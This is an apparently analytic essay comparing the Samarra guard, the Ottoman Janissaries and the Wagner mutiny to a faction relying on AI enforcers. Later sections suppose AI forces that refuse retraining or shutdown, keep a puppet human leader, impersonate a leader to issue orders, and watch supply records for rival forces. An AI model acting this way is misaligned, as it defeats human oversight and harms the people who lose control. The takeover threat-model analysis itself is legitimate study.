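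The next caliph, al-Muhtadi, had a different opportunity, because the ordinary soldiers had turned against their officers. Gordon distinguishes between the long-settled Turks from Baghdad, who led the guard, and newer arrivals from the steppe, and by 870 the leaders had grown much richer than the men. The mutineers asked for pay every two months, an end to the commanders' land grants, and a brother of the caliph as their general. Al-Muhtadi could not turn them into a dependable force. He wrote to one commander, Bayakbak, urging him to kill Musa, but Bayakbak showed Musa the letter. The caliph had Bayakbak executed, and many of his Turkish supporters then defected. He called on the people of Samarra for help, but few came, and the victors killed him in June.

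The caliphs also lost control well beyond the court. Hugh Kennedy's *The Decline and Fall of the First Muslim Empire* (2004) shows that by 870 Ahmad ibn Tulun, the son of a Turkish soldier, held Egypt and much of Syria, and the caliphs had lost the Iranian plateau except, at times, the province of Fars. Each lost province left them less revenue to pay the guard or hire anyone to oppose it.

### How al-Muwaffaq restored order

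The commanders next enthroned al-Mu'tamid, another son of al-Mutawakkil. Al-Mu'tamid's brother al-Muwaffaq took charge of the army, which in effect gave the mutineers of 870 the commander they had asked for. The soldiers knew al-Muwaffaq well, since he had led the Samarra troops in the siege of Baghdad. He allied himself with Musa, who became the most powerful general in the empire and remained so until his death in 877.

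Al-Muwaffaq also led the army in a war that it had its own reasons to win. Enslaved labourers known as the Zanj had revolted in southern Iraq in 869, threatening the farmland whose taxes paid the troops. The Iranian warlord Ya'qub ibn al-Layth marched on Baghdad in 876. Al-Muwaffaq defeated him that year and the Zanj in 883. He needed the soldiers for these campaigns, and they needed a prince who could raise money and hold the regiments together.

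Al-Muwaffaq therefore worked mainly to align the guard's interests with his own, and did little to override it. By the 880s he may have been strong enough to discipline any single general, but the army still had a say in who ruled. When he was dying in 891, soldiers freed his son, whom he had imprisoned, and the son took over his position. The son became the caliph al-Mu'tadid in 892, the year the court returned to Baghdad. The recovery had taken more than twenty years and did not last. In 936 a caliph handed the government to a general, and in 945 the Buyids, a family of Iranian soldiers, took Baghdad.

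The deaths of the leading Turkish commanders also helped al-Muwaffaq. Bugha the Elder, Utamish, Wasif, Bugha the Younger and Salih had all died or been killed by the end of January 870, and Musa was dead by 877. A faction that had lost control of its AI enforcers could not count on outliving them.

### Did slave armies shorten reigns?

One dynasty's bad decade proves little about armies of this kind. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long rulers lasted in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns in the two regions were about equally long in the eighth century. According to *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, a 2025 discussion of the study, they remained similar until some time in the tenth century, after which European rulers lasted longer, partly because fewer were overthrown.

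Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap to how each region raised soldiers. European kings relied on landowners who brought their own horses and armour, and so had to bargain with them. Muslim rulers imported military slaves, known as mamluks, and needed local notables less, so the notables never gained the power to constrain them. Blaydes and Chaney argue that such constraints made European kings safer. If they are right, a ruler who replaces local supporters with outsiders loses both a possible fallback force and the people whose bargains with him would have given them a reason to keep him in power.

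The difference in the length of reigns is better established than its cause. Much of the change came from European kings becoming safer, so the figures are not evidence that slave armies made Muslim rulers less safe than before. The timing also fits poorly, because the Samarra guard was deposing caliphs about a century before the two regions clearly diverged. Historians have largely ignored the study, and many reject "feudalism" as a category.

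Succession rules offer a rival explanation. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell argue that inheritance by the eldest son protected European kings because it gave the elite a known successor who was young enough to wait for the throne. In a later essay, *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, they report that among 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1800, those with this rule had longer reigns and fewer coups and civil wars. They suggest that succession may help to explain the gap Blaydes and Chaney found, since Muslim rulers were polygamous and generally did not adopt the rule. This fits Samarra rather well, since the commanders could choose among many brothers and cousins, and much of what they did in 861 and 862 came from fear that the wrong one would inherit.

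Smith (2025), in *Storm from the Steppes*, asks why some regions kept father-to-son succession. In data on more than 300 Eurasian dynasties between 1000 and 1799, rulers under that system averaged just over 15 years in office, compared with about 6 under other systems. Smith argues that it survived mainly in places out of reach of Inner Asian cavalry, whose way of war favoured proven commanders over young heirs. The data begin after the events at Samarra, but the argument implies that the kind of war a region faced could have led to both slave soldiers and short reigns.

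Reign length is a poor measure of a caliph's control. Average reigns do reflect the crisis after al-Mutawakkil, falling from about 11 years for the ten Abbasid caliphs up to him to about two for the next four. But al-Mu'tamid, who came next, would look secure in a data set of reigns because he reigned for 22 years, longer than any other caliph at Samarra. His brother ran the state, and when al-Mu'tamid tried to escape to Ibn Tulun's territory in 882, the governor of Mosul sent him back.

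### Would an AI force need a caliph?

The caliphs could exploit the guards' quarrels, wages and fears. Al-Mu'tazz could destroy Bugha the Younger because other soldiers were willing to see him removed. Copies of one AI model might give a ruler nothing similar to exploit, though they would still need electricity, spare parts and repairs. But the guards' divisions also caused much of the killing. A united guard might have picked one compliant caliph and left him alone, so a uniform machine force could be less violent than the Turks and harder to remove.

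The Turks also needed a caliph. None of their generals claimed the title, because Muslims expected the caliph to come from the Prophet's kin, and governors and taxpayers were unlikely to obey a former slave who took it. Without their recognition, there would have been less revenue, and the soldiers' pay depended on that revenue. This protected the office much more than the individual caliph, since the family had plenty of other princes. When al-Musta'in left for Baghdad, the soldiers he left behind proclaimed another caliph.

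Later armies varied in how long they kept the old dynasty on the throne. The Buyids kept the Abbasid caliphs for more than a century, and the Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' infantry, deposed sultans but kept the dynasty. *The Sons of al-Nāṣir Muḥammad and the Politics of Puppets* (Bauden, 2009) counts twelve of one sultan's descendants who took the throne in Egypt between 1341 and 1382. Most were young, and historians generally describe them as puppets of the commanders. Then a commander named Barquq took the throne himself. In Egypt a former slave soldier could be sultan, so the commanders didn't need a puppet once one of them was strong enough to rule.

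An AI force that had stopped obeying might keep a human leader for the same practical reason. If people still ran the power stations, chip factories and banks, many would go on working for a recognised government but might resist an openly disobedient machine army. Foreign states might intervene if they knew the force had stopped obeying. The force could let the leader sign laws and receive ambassadors while it ignored any order to retrain it or switch it off. The leader's protection would weaken as machines took over the remaining work, and it would disappear if they no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

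The leader would have little bargaining power even before then. A caliph could at least try to flee and take his legitimacy with him, as al-Musta'in and al-Mu'tamid did. An AI system that could imitate a leader's voice, face and signature might keep issuing orders in his name after he fled or refused to cooperate, at least until he convinced people that the orders were fake.

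## The Ottoman sultans and the Janissaries, 1622–1826

The Abbasid caliphs never freed themselves from the guard at Samarra. The Ottoman sultans, who ruled a later Muslim empire from Istanbul, had a similar problem with their standing infantry, the Janissaries, but one sultan eventually got rid of them. Osman II reportedly planned to raise another army, and his soldiers killed him in 1622. Selim III raised one, and rebels deposed him in 1807. Mahmud II spent years gathering allies and weapons before he destroyed the corps in June 1826. Two years later he had to fight Russia with an army that was not ready.

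### What made the corps hard to remove

The early sultans built the Janissary corps to depend on them alone. Recruiters took boys from Christian families in the Balkans and Anatolia, and a decree of the early sixteenth century set the rate at one boy for every forty households (Şimşek, 2015, *The Grand Strategy of the Ottoman Empire, 1826-1841*). The boys worked on Turkish farms, learned the language and converted to Islam. Most then lived in barracks, apart from the rest of society.

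This levy supplied too few men for the longer wars of the seventeenth century, and the last one probably took place in the early 1700s. By the end of that century the Janissaries had become a settled part of city life. Artisans, shopkeepers, porters and lower-ranking clergy joined their revolts, and many ordinary people shared their Bektashi faith, an unorthodox form of Islam. The Janissaries also had their weapons and main barracks in the capital, within marching distance of the palace. *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions*, the introduction to a book on the revolt of 1807, counts 19 uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1826, six of which deposed the sultan. Most of the rebels were soldiers, though not all of the soldiers were Janissaries.

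The payroll gave more people a reason to defend the corps, because many who had never served as soldiers would lose income if it were abolished. Members held pay tickets, which people bought and sold as an investment. The state was paying 114,497 ticket holders in 1811, but few of them fought. When the government wanted 30,000 salaried troops for a war with Russia in 1791, the Janissaries offered 6,000, and a report to the sultan warned that no more than 1,000 would reach the front.

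Since the sultan could not easily replace the Janissaries, they could make large demands. In 1821 their officers won seats on the imperial council, where they influenced policy for about two years. In 1822 their threat of revolt led Mahmud to dismiss and then execute Halet Efendi, one of his closest advisers. They blamed Halet for a hard line against Greek rebels that might start another war with Russia, in which they expected to make up a large share of the dead.

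### Osman II and the army he never raised

Osman II, a young sultan, led a disappointing campaign in Poland in 1621 and blamed the Janissaries' poor discipline. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reports that he held a roll call on his return and found fewer men than the pay register listed. According to TheCollector's *The (Very) Tragic End of Osman II, the Reformist Ottoman Sultan*, he planned to replace the Janissaries with Anatolian peasants who had experience as mercenaries, recruiting them on the way to Mecca under cover of a pilgrimage. The Janissaries found out, though nobody knows how, and stormed the palace in May 1622. They found Osman's predecessor Mustafa confined there and put him back on the throne, and Osman died soon afterward.

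The story of the secret army may come partly from the rebels who killed Osman. Tezcan (2009), in *The history of a "primary source"*, shows that a short chronicle by a former Janissary named Tughi decisively influenced how later Ottoman historians told it. The rebels needed to justify killing a sultan, and a plot to destroy them would have been a good justification. If the plan was real, Osman revealed his intentions before he had a single regiment to protect him. Even if it was only a rumour, the Janissaries could act on it, and he had no force to stop them.

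### Selim III and the regiments that stayed idle

Selim III came to the throne in 1789, during a losing war with Russia and Austria. *The Origins of Ottoman Military Reform* (Shaw, 1965) explains that Selim first tried to reform the Janissaries, then gave up and began building a new army meant to replace them eventually. European officers trained it, and a separate treasury paid for it. By 1806 it had about 25,000 men on its rolls, some in Istanbul and some in the provinces.

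Selim did not hide this army, and the new taxes that paid for it were unpopular. The favoured officials who ran the reforms also made enemies by crowding out others. In the summer of 1806 he tried to station regiments in the Balkans, but local magnates and Janissary garrisons confronted them near Edirne, and the regiments withdrew. *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions* disputes the old view that the revolt that followed was simply a reaction against Western reform, and gives more weight to inflation, migration to the cities, a shortage of revenue, and rivalry between officials in power and those they had excluded.

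On 25 May 1807 auxiliary troops at the forts on the Bosphorus heard that they would have to wear the new army's uniform. They killed a commander and marched on the city, where Janissaries and civilians joined them. Selim announced that he was abolishing his new army and let the rebels kill eleven of his statesmen. The rebels then demanded that his cousin Mustafa IV replace him, and by 29 May Mustafa was sultan.

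The new regiments in the capital did nothing during these four days. Şimşek writes that Selim and his advisers could not respond in force, and the deputy grand vizier and the head of the clergy both supported the revolt. Selim had the second army that Osman lacked, but no leaders willing and able to use it. When he abolished the new regiments, he gave up his last means of resisting the next demand.

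### How Mahmud II prepared

A provincial strongman, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, marched on Istanbul in 1808 to restore Selim. Mustafa IV had Selim killed before Alemdar could reach him, so Alemdar enthroned Mahmud II, Mustafa's half-brother, and the two began another European-style force. That November the Janissaries rebelled and killed Alemdar. Mahmud defended the palace with 4,000 to 5,000 men and ordered his warships to shell Janissary positions in the city, which started fires that may have killed thousands of residents. He also had Mustafa executed, which left no other male heir for the rebels to enthrone. This probably helped to save Mahmud, since the rebels of 1622 and 1807 had each replaced the sultan with one of his relatives. After three days both sides accepted a truce, and Mahmud gave up the new force.

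Historians disagree about whether Mahmud spent the next eighteen years planning revenge. Şimşek warns against inferring a plan from the outcome, since no document sets one out. Mahmud certainly waited when he was weak. In 1815 the Janissaries killed their own commander, who had been arresting troublesome officers on the palace's orders, and Mahmud did not retaliate.

Mahmud meanwhile strengthened the artillery, whose gunners had sided with the Janissaries in 1808. By 1826 he had reformed their units, raised their pay and increased their numbers to about 14,400 on paper. He promoted experienced soldiers whom he trusted, including Ağa Hüseyin Pasha, a former commander of the Janissaries. In November 1825 he appointed a new head of the clergy who he thought would cooperate. About thirty years later the statesman Ahmed Vefik told an English visitor that Mahmud had also discharged the Janissaries'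 best officers and befriended them, leaving the stupid ones in command.

In May 1826 Mahmud proposed a new unit of drilled musketeers, with 150 men from each of the 51 Janissary companies in the capital. The clergy approved it, and about 140 Janissary officers signed the agreement. Şimşek points out that either response would have suited the sultan, who would gain a trained force if the Janissaries complied and have the law and most of the elite behind him if they rebelled. Mahmud had brought 3,000 mercenaries to the city in case of a revolt.

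The unit began drilling on 12 June, and the Janissaries rose two nights later. They attacked the houses of officials they held responsible, but the palace had warned most of them to leave. The next day Mahmud brought out the sacred banner of the Prophet and called on Muslims to fight the rebels. Gunners, marines and sappers answered, along with about 3,500 theology students and an unknown number of armed residents. A chronicler put the attacking force at more than 10,000. Şimşek thinks only about 3,000 Janissaries fought, a small fraction of those on the payroll. Cannon broke down the barracks gate, the buildings burned, and the main fighting ended the same day. Estimates of the dead in the battle and the executions that followed range from about 800 to 8,000.

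Mahmud kept only some of his preparations secret. He marked one decree about extending his influence in the corps as top secret and had some sensitive orders passed on by word of mouth. A French observer reported that the palace had bought 50,000 muskets from Liège and hidden them three months before the fighting. But the Austrian ambassador knew by October 1825 that a military reform was coming, and anyone could see the artillery growing. Mahmud needed to hide only what he might do with the artillery, and the force that would defeat the Janissaries was already in the city by the time they understood the danger.

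### The price of the gap

Loyal gunners and armed students were enough to win a street battle but not to replace a field army. Mahmud founded a new infantry at once and hoped it would eventually reach 100,000 men or more. Russia invaded on 8 May 1828, less than two years after he destroyed the old corps. Şimşek's figures show how slowly the new army grew.

| Date | Troops | What the count covers |
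|---|---|---|
| July 1827 | 24,986 | Regular infantry |
| September 1828 | At least 14,449 | Regular infantry and cavalry |
| 1831 | 13,605 | Infantry, cavalry and artillery, without fortress gunners |
| February 1837 | 47,639 | Infantry, cavalry and artillery |
| 1840–41 | 123,479 | Active troops, reservists and fortress gunners |
| 1853 | 158,564 | Regulars and reservists for the Crimean War |

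The counts cover different categories, so they show only a rough trend. The new army found it harder to keep men than to recruit them. It had taken in some 161,000 conscripts by 1837, but fewer than a third were still in effective service. Death, disability and desertion accounted for much of the loss.

Russia sent about 115,000 troops to the Balkan front. The Ottomans defended their Danube fortresses stubbornly in 1828 but lost the decisive field battle in June 1829, and in August the garrison of Edirne surrendered without a fight. The peace treaty gave Russia control of the eastern Black Sea coast and a huge indemnity, and secured Greek independence.

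Removing the Janissaries probably made the defeat by Russia worse, but the empire might have lost even with them. Şimşek judges that the new formations were too few and too poorly trained for a major war, and some historians have described the empire as temporarily defenceless after 1826. But the Greek revolt had already drained the treasury, and British, French and Russian ships had destroyed the Ottoman fleet in 1827. Senior officials had expected to lose a war with Russia even in May 1826, when the Janissaries still existed. The corps was undisciplined but not useless. Nearly 8,000 soldiers, most of them probably Janissaries, died in offensives that retook two Danube fortresses from Russia in 1811.

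The Ottoman army remained weak after the war. In December 1832 Mehmed Ali, the governor of Egypt, whose European-style army was several years older than Mahmud's, routed the sultan's forces at Konya in central Anatolia. Mahmud had no substantial force left between the Egyptians and his capital, so he accepted the help of about 14,000 Russian soldiers. In return, he promised to close the Dardanelles to foreign warships if anyone attacked Russia. He no longer depended on the Janissaries, but for a few months he depended on the army that had beaten him in 1829. Ottoman forces took about a generation to recover fully. By the winter of 1853–54 they could win battles against Russia on the Danube before British and French forces joined the fighting.

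### What the sultan's subjects lost

Official chroniclers called the destruction of the Janissary corps the "Auspicious Event" and portrayed its members as cowards and heretics. A newer school of historians views them more favorably. The history blog Executed Today summarizes the argument that the Janissaries had come to represent artisans, guilds and other groups with some independence from the state, and were destroyed because of these ties.

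Events after 1826 partly support this view. Şimşek finds that no minister, cleric, commander or provincial notable could now effectively check Mahmud, and that only revolts, foreign wars and a shortage of money limited him. An adviser told him that he had not been the true ruler while the Janissaries existed. By the late 1830s the state was collecting nearly three times as much revenue, measured in silver, as in 1809. By the mid-1840s it had taken perhaps 300,000 men into the army, more than a tenth of the Muslim males in its censuses. It also deported large numbers of porters, boatmen and other workers from Istanbul. Officials promised to keep paying the ticket holders, then persecuted those who came for their money, and people soon stopped coming.

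But the Janissaries also harmed ordinary people. In 1821, on their way to fight Greek rebels, they looted Christian houses in Istanbul, then helped devastate what is now Romania. Their resistance often served their own pay and safety. A self-interested armed group can still force a ruler to bargain, and ordinary people may benefit even if nobody intended it.

*Chasing Janissary Ghosts* (Sunar, 2022) describes Mahmud's continuing fear of a Janissary uprising after he had abolished the corps. He still needed soldiers, and his officials wanted recruits who were young, rootless, obedient and isolated from the population. Earlier sultans had wanted much the same qualities in Janissaries.

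### Could a faction prepare a replacement in secret?

The three attempts suggest that a ruler can break free of a dangerous enforcer only if a second force already exists and its commanders are willing to use it. A faction that depended on AI enforcers would have to meet the same conditions, possibly while AI systems also carried its messages, paid its staff and ordered its supplies.

Spoken orders would still work among a few people in a room without microphones, but assembling thousands of fighters also takes wages, food, weapons and somewhere to train. Mahmud's 50,000 muskets had to be made in a factory, shipped across Europe and stored. A system with access to purchasing, customs and payroll records could detect such a shipment without overhearing any order. If the faction switched entirely to cash and paper, the sudden gaps in the records might be just as noticeable.

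The faction could better disguise a force by giving it an ordinary purpose, like that of Mahmud's artillery. It could enlarge a border guard or a disaster-relief service without mentioning its other use. This might deceive a system that checked for hostile intentions, but would be less likely to deceive one that treated any armed body outside its control as a threat, whatever its purpose. The Janissaries had less reason to worry about the gunners, who belonged to the old army and had sided with them in 1808.

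The machines might also be less watchful than this assumes. Separate systems might not share what they saw, and a large state makes many unexplained purchases. A system could refuse retraining and still not monitor who was buying rifles. Mahmud succeeded even though his secret had partly leaked, because the Janissaries did not act on the signs in time. But a faction could not know in advance how closely its machines were watching, and if it guessed wrong, its plan could be exposed before it had a force ready, as Osman's was.

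A faction that kept a human force from the start would avoid most of this difficulty. It would have no unusual recruitment to hide, and the machines would have worked beside the force since they entered service. But the faction would have to decide to keep the force while the machines still seemed reliable.

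## The Wagner mutiny of 2023 and the case for keeping a second force

In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that fought for the Russian state, turned on the defence ministry. It seized a regional military headquarters and sent a column towards Moscow. President Vladimir Putin still had the regular army, the National Guard and the security services, so unlike Mahmud II, he did not need to spend years building up a second force. Few members of these forces fought, but the mutiny still ended within about a day, and the state broke Wagner up over the following months.

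### A private army inside the state

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a former convict turned St Petersburg restaurateur and confidant of Putin, founded Wagner in 2014. Russian law prohibited private military companies, but the government funded this one and used it in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Wagner became much more valuable in 2022, when the army was losing men in Ukraine and Putin was putting off a call-up of reservists. Prigozhin got permission to recruit prisoners in exchange for their freedom, and his force grew from about 8,000 in April to more than 50,000 in December. Putin later said the state had spent about $3.25 billion in a year on Wagner's operations in Ukraine and on payments to Prigozhin (Fortune, 2023). *Russia after the Wagner Mutiny* (2023), a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls the arrangement a gamble with the monopoly on violence.

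During the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, Prigozhin used the state's dependence on him. He accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of starving his men of ammunition, and threatened to pull out unless he got more. This hold-up worked best while the army had no replacement for Wagner. By the summer it had one. Regular troops had taken over in Bakhmut, and Wagner had stopped recruiting prisoners, apparently because the government no longer allowed it. According to CEPA, an American research centre, the slow progress of Ukraine's counteroffensive also showed the Kremlin that the army could hold its lines without Wagner.

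On 10 June the defence ministry ordered Wagner to sign contracts with it before 1 July. The contracts would have put Wagner under Shoigu's command and threatened Prigozhin's profitable business in Africa. He refused to sign and tried unsuccessfully to get round the order. The deadline left him three weeks in which he still commanded an army. He struck first, as the Turkish guards at Samarra had done in 861 when the caliph was recruiting troops to replace them.

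### From Rostov towards Moscow

Western officials later said that Prigozhin had planned to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov during their visit to southern Russia. The Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic security agency, reportedly discovered the plan two days beforehand, so he had to start early and improvise. On the evening of 23 June, he claimed that the army had attacked his camps, which the Defence Ministry denied, and announced a "march of justice" against the military's leaders.

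By the next morning Prigozhin's men held the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don. An armoured column drove about 780 kilometres north and stopped some 200 kilometres from Moscow, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Chatham House's *Putin has limited options after the Prigozhin mutiny* (2023) puts the number of mutineers at around 10,000, though other estimates range from 8,000 to 25,000.

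Most ground troops along the route did nothing to stop Wagner's advance, and the army concentrated its defences on the approach to Moscow. Russian aircraft did attack the column, so Fortune's description of the advance as virtually unopposed is fair only for the ground. Wagner's mobile air defences shot down several helicopters and an airborne command plane, killing at least ten airmen.

The Chatham House article, written two days later, says that parts of the army and the security services had clearly colluded with Prigozhin. Some officers may have done so. American officials said that General Sergei Surovikin, who was close to Wagner, had known of the plan. But inaction is weak evidence of collusion. Kremlin officials reportedly took the announcement for a bluff until Rostov fell, so many commanders may have had no orders. A soldier who is unsure who will win also has good reason to wait.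 Surovikin refused to join, and an opinion article in Common Dreams argues that after his refusal no other general was likely to join.

Putin went on television that morning to denounce the mutiny as treason and promise to crush it. By evening he had accepted a deal brokered by the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko. Prigozhin and his men could move to Belarus, and the state would drop the charges. Sam Greene, a political scientist at CEPA, thinks Putin froze because he did not want to admit that Prigozhin had cornered him or to make Prigozhin a martyr.

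Analysts disagree about what Prigozhin wanted. CEPA holds that he sought better terms from Putin and never meant to topple him. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes the event as a mixture of mutiny, coup and rebellion, and points to a promise that Russia would soon have a new president. The disagreement affects how much credit the loyal forces deserve, because if Prigozhin only wanted to bargain, he might have stopped short of Moscow even if the road had been open.

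### What the forces that barely fought contributed

On 27 June Putin assembled some 2,500 troops and security officers in the Kremlin and told them that they had stopped a civil war. According to the state news agency TASS, he thanked another group of soldiers for their "readiness" to repel the mutiny, though most of them had not had to act. He also said that no combat units had needed to leave the front in Ukraine, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Putin Thanks Servicemen for Stopping Civil War During Wagner Rebellion* (2023). Putin had obvious reasons to flatter the army, but the lack of a Ukrainian breakthrough on the weekend of the mutiny supports his claim about the front.

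The loyal forces probably helped by limiting what Prigozhin could hope to achieve. Western officials believed his plan depended on part of the army joining him. When it did not, he was leading perhaps 10,000 men towards a city of some 13 million people, defended by dug-in troops. He might still have reached the Kremlin, but he could not have expected to hold it, let alone run the war, without the generals. This is an inference from his situation, because he never gave a reliable account of why he turned back.

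After the mutiny, Putin told Wagner's fighters that they could sign contracts with the defence ministry, go home or leave for Belarus. Wagner handed over its heavy weapons in July, and some of its men later served in the National Guard. One estimate puts Wagner's strength at 85,000 in 2023 and 5,000 in 2024. Prigozhin died on 23 August, exactly two months after the mutiny began, when his plane exploded with other Wagner leaders on board. Many people believe the Kremlin arranged the explosion, which the Kremlin denies. Shoigu, whose removal Prigozhin had demanded, remained defence minister until May 2024.

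Putin had a large fallback force and needed almost no time to rebuild, because the army already had the officers, depots and payroll to take over Wagner's men and its share of the fighting. Prigozhin got an amnesty, but it did not protect him for long. If Wagner had been the only force in the field, Putin could hardly have ordered it to sign the contracts, and after a mutiny he would have had to give Prigozhin most of what he asked for.

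A faction could also take the mutiny as a reason not to keep a second force. Wagner stood outside the regular chain of command, as second forces usually do, and the Kremlin had armed it because it fought well. Wagner made up for the army's weakness in 2022, then marched on Moscow in 2023.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army that can protect a government from its enemies can also overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A faction with an AI army faces the same problem if it keeps a human force as a check, because a force strong enough to stop the machines may also be strong enough to remove the faction.

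*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) reduces the problem to a game between a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Afterwards an enemy attacks, and whoever is in charge must defeat it or lose everything. The forces that would fight the enemy are equally useful for a coup. In any fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength.

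The enemy is still there after the coup, which earlier accounts of the dilemma had neglected. A general who fears that he will lose to the enemy has less to gain from seizing power, because he would not enjoy it for long. Suppose that ruling is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth 0.25 and a coup costs him 0.30, the values that McMahon and Slantchev use for their graphs. If his army is four times as strong as the ruler's palace guard, a coup will succeed 80 per cent of the time. His choice then depends on the enemy:

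| General's choice | Expected value if the enemy is as strong as his army | Expected value if the enemy is a quarter as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay loyal | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Attempt a coup | 0.10 | 0.34 |

He stays loyal against the strong enemy and rebels against the weak one. More generally, let *S* be the general's strength, *T* the enemy's, *b* the value of his present position and *c* the cost of a coup, with the palace guard's strength set at 1. He stays loyal if

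*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

If the ruler and the general both know how strong the enemy is, the ruler can work out how large an army she can give him without tempting him to stage a coup. She picks the most capable general from a group that already does well under her rule, and gives him an army of that size. Coups never happen in this version of the game, but the army may be too weak for the enemy it faces.

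The dilemma returns when only the general knows how serious the threat is. A ruler who thinks the enemy is probably weak gives him a small army, which stays loyal but may lose the war. A ruler who thinks the enemy is probably strong gives him a larger one, and he turns it on her if he knows the enemy is weak. In this model, coups happen because the ruler and the general disagree about the danger, not because of the danger itself.

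Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that an army can also be disloyal by standing aside while outsiders bring the ruler down. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to fight for a ruler who is losing. Paine concludes that a competent army will be loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone at the top. The behaviour of the troops around Rostov fits this account. Prigozhin was threatening the defence minister and perhaps the president, but an ordinary colonel could expect to keep his job whoever won.

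### What a second force does to coups

Both models are theoretical arguments about incentives. The fullest evidence on whether a second force protects a ruler comes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who studies counterbalancing, the practice of keeping presidential guards, militarised police or other armed bodies outside the military's command. Summarising her 2020 book in *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, which she compiled from more than 2,200 documents and other sources. She included rulers who fell as well as those who survived, whereas many earlier studies looked mainly at successes.

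De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the army with a second force. To learn why, she examined sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed. A second force might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since its officers seldom meet the army's. Its members might also resist a coup because they expect the new rulers to disband or demote them. The second explanation fitted the cases better.

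Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts. An attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight, perhaps because regular officers resented the rival. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* notes De Bruin's caution that rulers who already expect a coup are the most likely to create a new force, so the danger may have come first. The type of force also seemed to matter. New militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police showed no significant link. This distinction is only a rough guide, since the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966 after he had built up a presidential guard.

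A second force also makes a coup more likely to grow into a civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and a coup in 1965 that led to a war. A war may be better for the ruler than a quick defeat, but it is much worse for most other people.

Other researchers have reached somewhat different results. McMahon and Slantchev cite a 2012 study by Jonathan Powell that linked parallel forces and similar measures to fewer coup attempts as well as fewer successful coups. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, doubts that counterbalancing prevents coups at all and wants De Bruin's result on coup success tested with other measures of success. It is therefore fairly well supported that a second force helps defeat coup attempts, but its effect on how often people attempt them is uncertain. The studies also concern coups by soldiers. De Bruin excludes cases in which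 a sitting leader seizes more power, so her data do not cover a faction carrying out its own power grab.

### Whom would the people in a mixed force side with?

No state has yet had a human reserve to check an army of machines, so any answer has to be inferred from these models and cases. Applied to such a reserve, McMahon and Slantchev's game would have the machines as the enemy and the reserve's commander as the general.

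The reserve would have the least reason to rebel while the machines were openly disobeying, because a commander who overthrew the faction then would have to fight the machines too. A coup would be more tempting while the machines behaved well, particularly if they would obey whoever held the right codes or office, since the commander could then take control of them. The faction would therefore have most to fear from the reserve in the years when the machines gave no trouble. The reserve would also seem unnecessary in those years, and the faction might well dismiss it.

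The reserve's engineers would probably know more than the faction about how dangerous the machines were, but the faction could not simply trust their answer because they would have their own interests in it. *Appendix C*, a supplement to McMahon and Slantchev's article, points out that armies may hide or distort what they know about a threat because they and their rulers want different things. A reserve that exaggerated the danger could obtain more weapons than it needed against the machines and use the surplus against the faction. Inspectors from outside the reserve would help if the faction could find any it trusted.

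Suppose instead that the machines stopped obeying and the reserve had to choose a side. Paine's argument and De Bruin's cases suggest that it would fight if its members expected to lose their positions or their lives under the new order. If the AI system left the soldiers' pay and barracks alone, many might stand aside, as the troops around Rostov did. The system could also offer the commander the presidency, since it might still need a human leader whom other people recognised. A sensible commander would doubt the offer because, like Prigozhin, he would be accepting a promise from a stronger party, and he could not enforce it once his soldiers had disarmed.

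The faction's own promises would be hardly more credible. It would already have dismissed most of its soldiers and police to be rid of rivals, and those who remained could expect to be dismissed too once it fully trusted the machines. They would have reason to act for themselves before then, much as Prigozhin acted before 1 July. The faction could reduce this danger by giving the reserve powers that are hard to take back, such as seats in government or control of its own budget, but the faction bought the machines to avoid sharing power.

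A human force and a machine force could also each protect the faction against the other. If the machines obeyed the faction, they would help to defeat a human coup, and if they disobeyed, the human force could help to defeat them. De Bruin's sixteen cases suggest that this would depend less on keeping the two forces apart than on each having something to lose if the other won. People plainly could lose a great deal. An AI system might resist a human coup for the same reason, or it might simply obey the winner, depending on what it was trained to do. Splitting the machines into separate forces might add another check, though they could all fail together.

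### A force that can disable the machines but not govern

A faction might try to escape the dilemma by keeping a smaller, more specialised force, perhaps two thousand engineers and guards who could cut the power to the charging depots, jam the command links and destroy the spare parts. This force could stop the machines, but with few vehicles, no bases in the capital and no experience of running ministries, it would struggle to rule the country.

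McMahon and Slantchev assume that military strength is equally useful against an enemy and against the ruler, but they concede that some equipment, such as submarines and fighter jets, may be of little use in a coup. Their formula can be changed to separate the two kinds of strength, though they do not do this themselves. With the values used earlier, the commander would then stay loyal whenever his chance of winning a coup was 55 per cent or less, however good his corps was at fighting machines. The faction could therefore equip the corps generously for fighting machines, and only for that.

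This no longer holds if machines also guard the palace. A corps that can switch off the army can then switch off the faction's protection too, so its coup is more likely to succeed. It would not need to govern afterwards, because it could let a politician, a foreign state or a crowd take power. Small forces have often been enough to start a coup, and Prigozhin got within 200 kilometres of Moscow with a small fraction of Russia's armed men. Even without a coup, the corps could threaten to disable the machines unless the faction met its demands.

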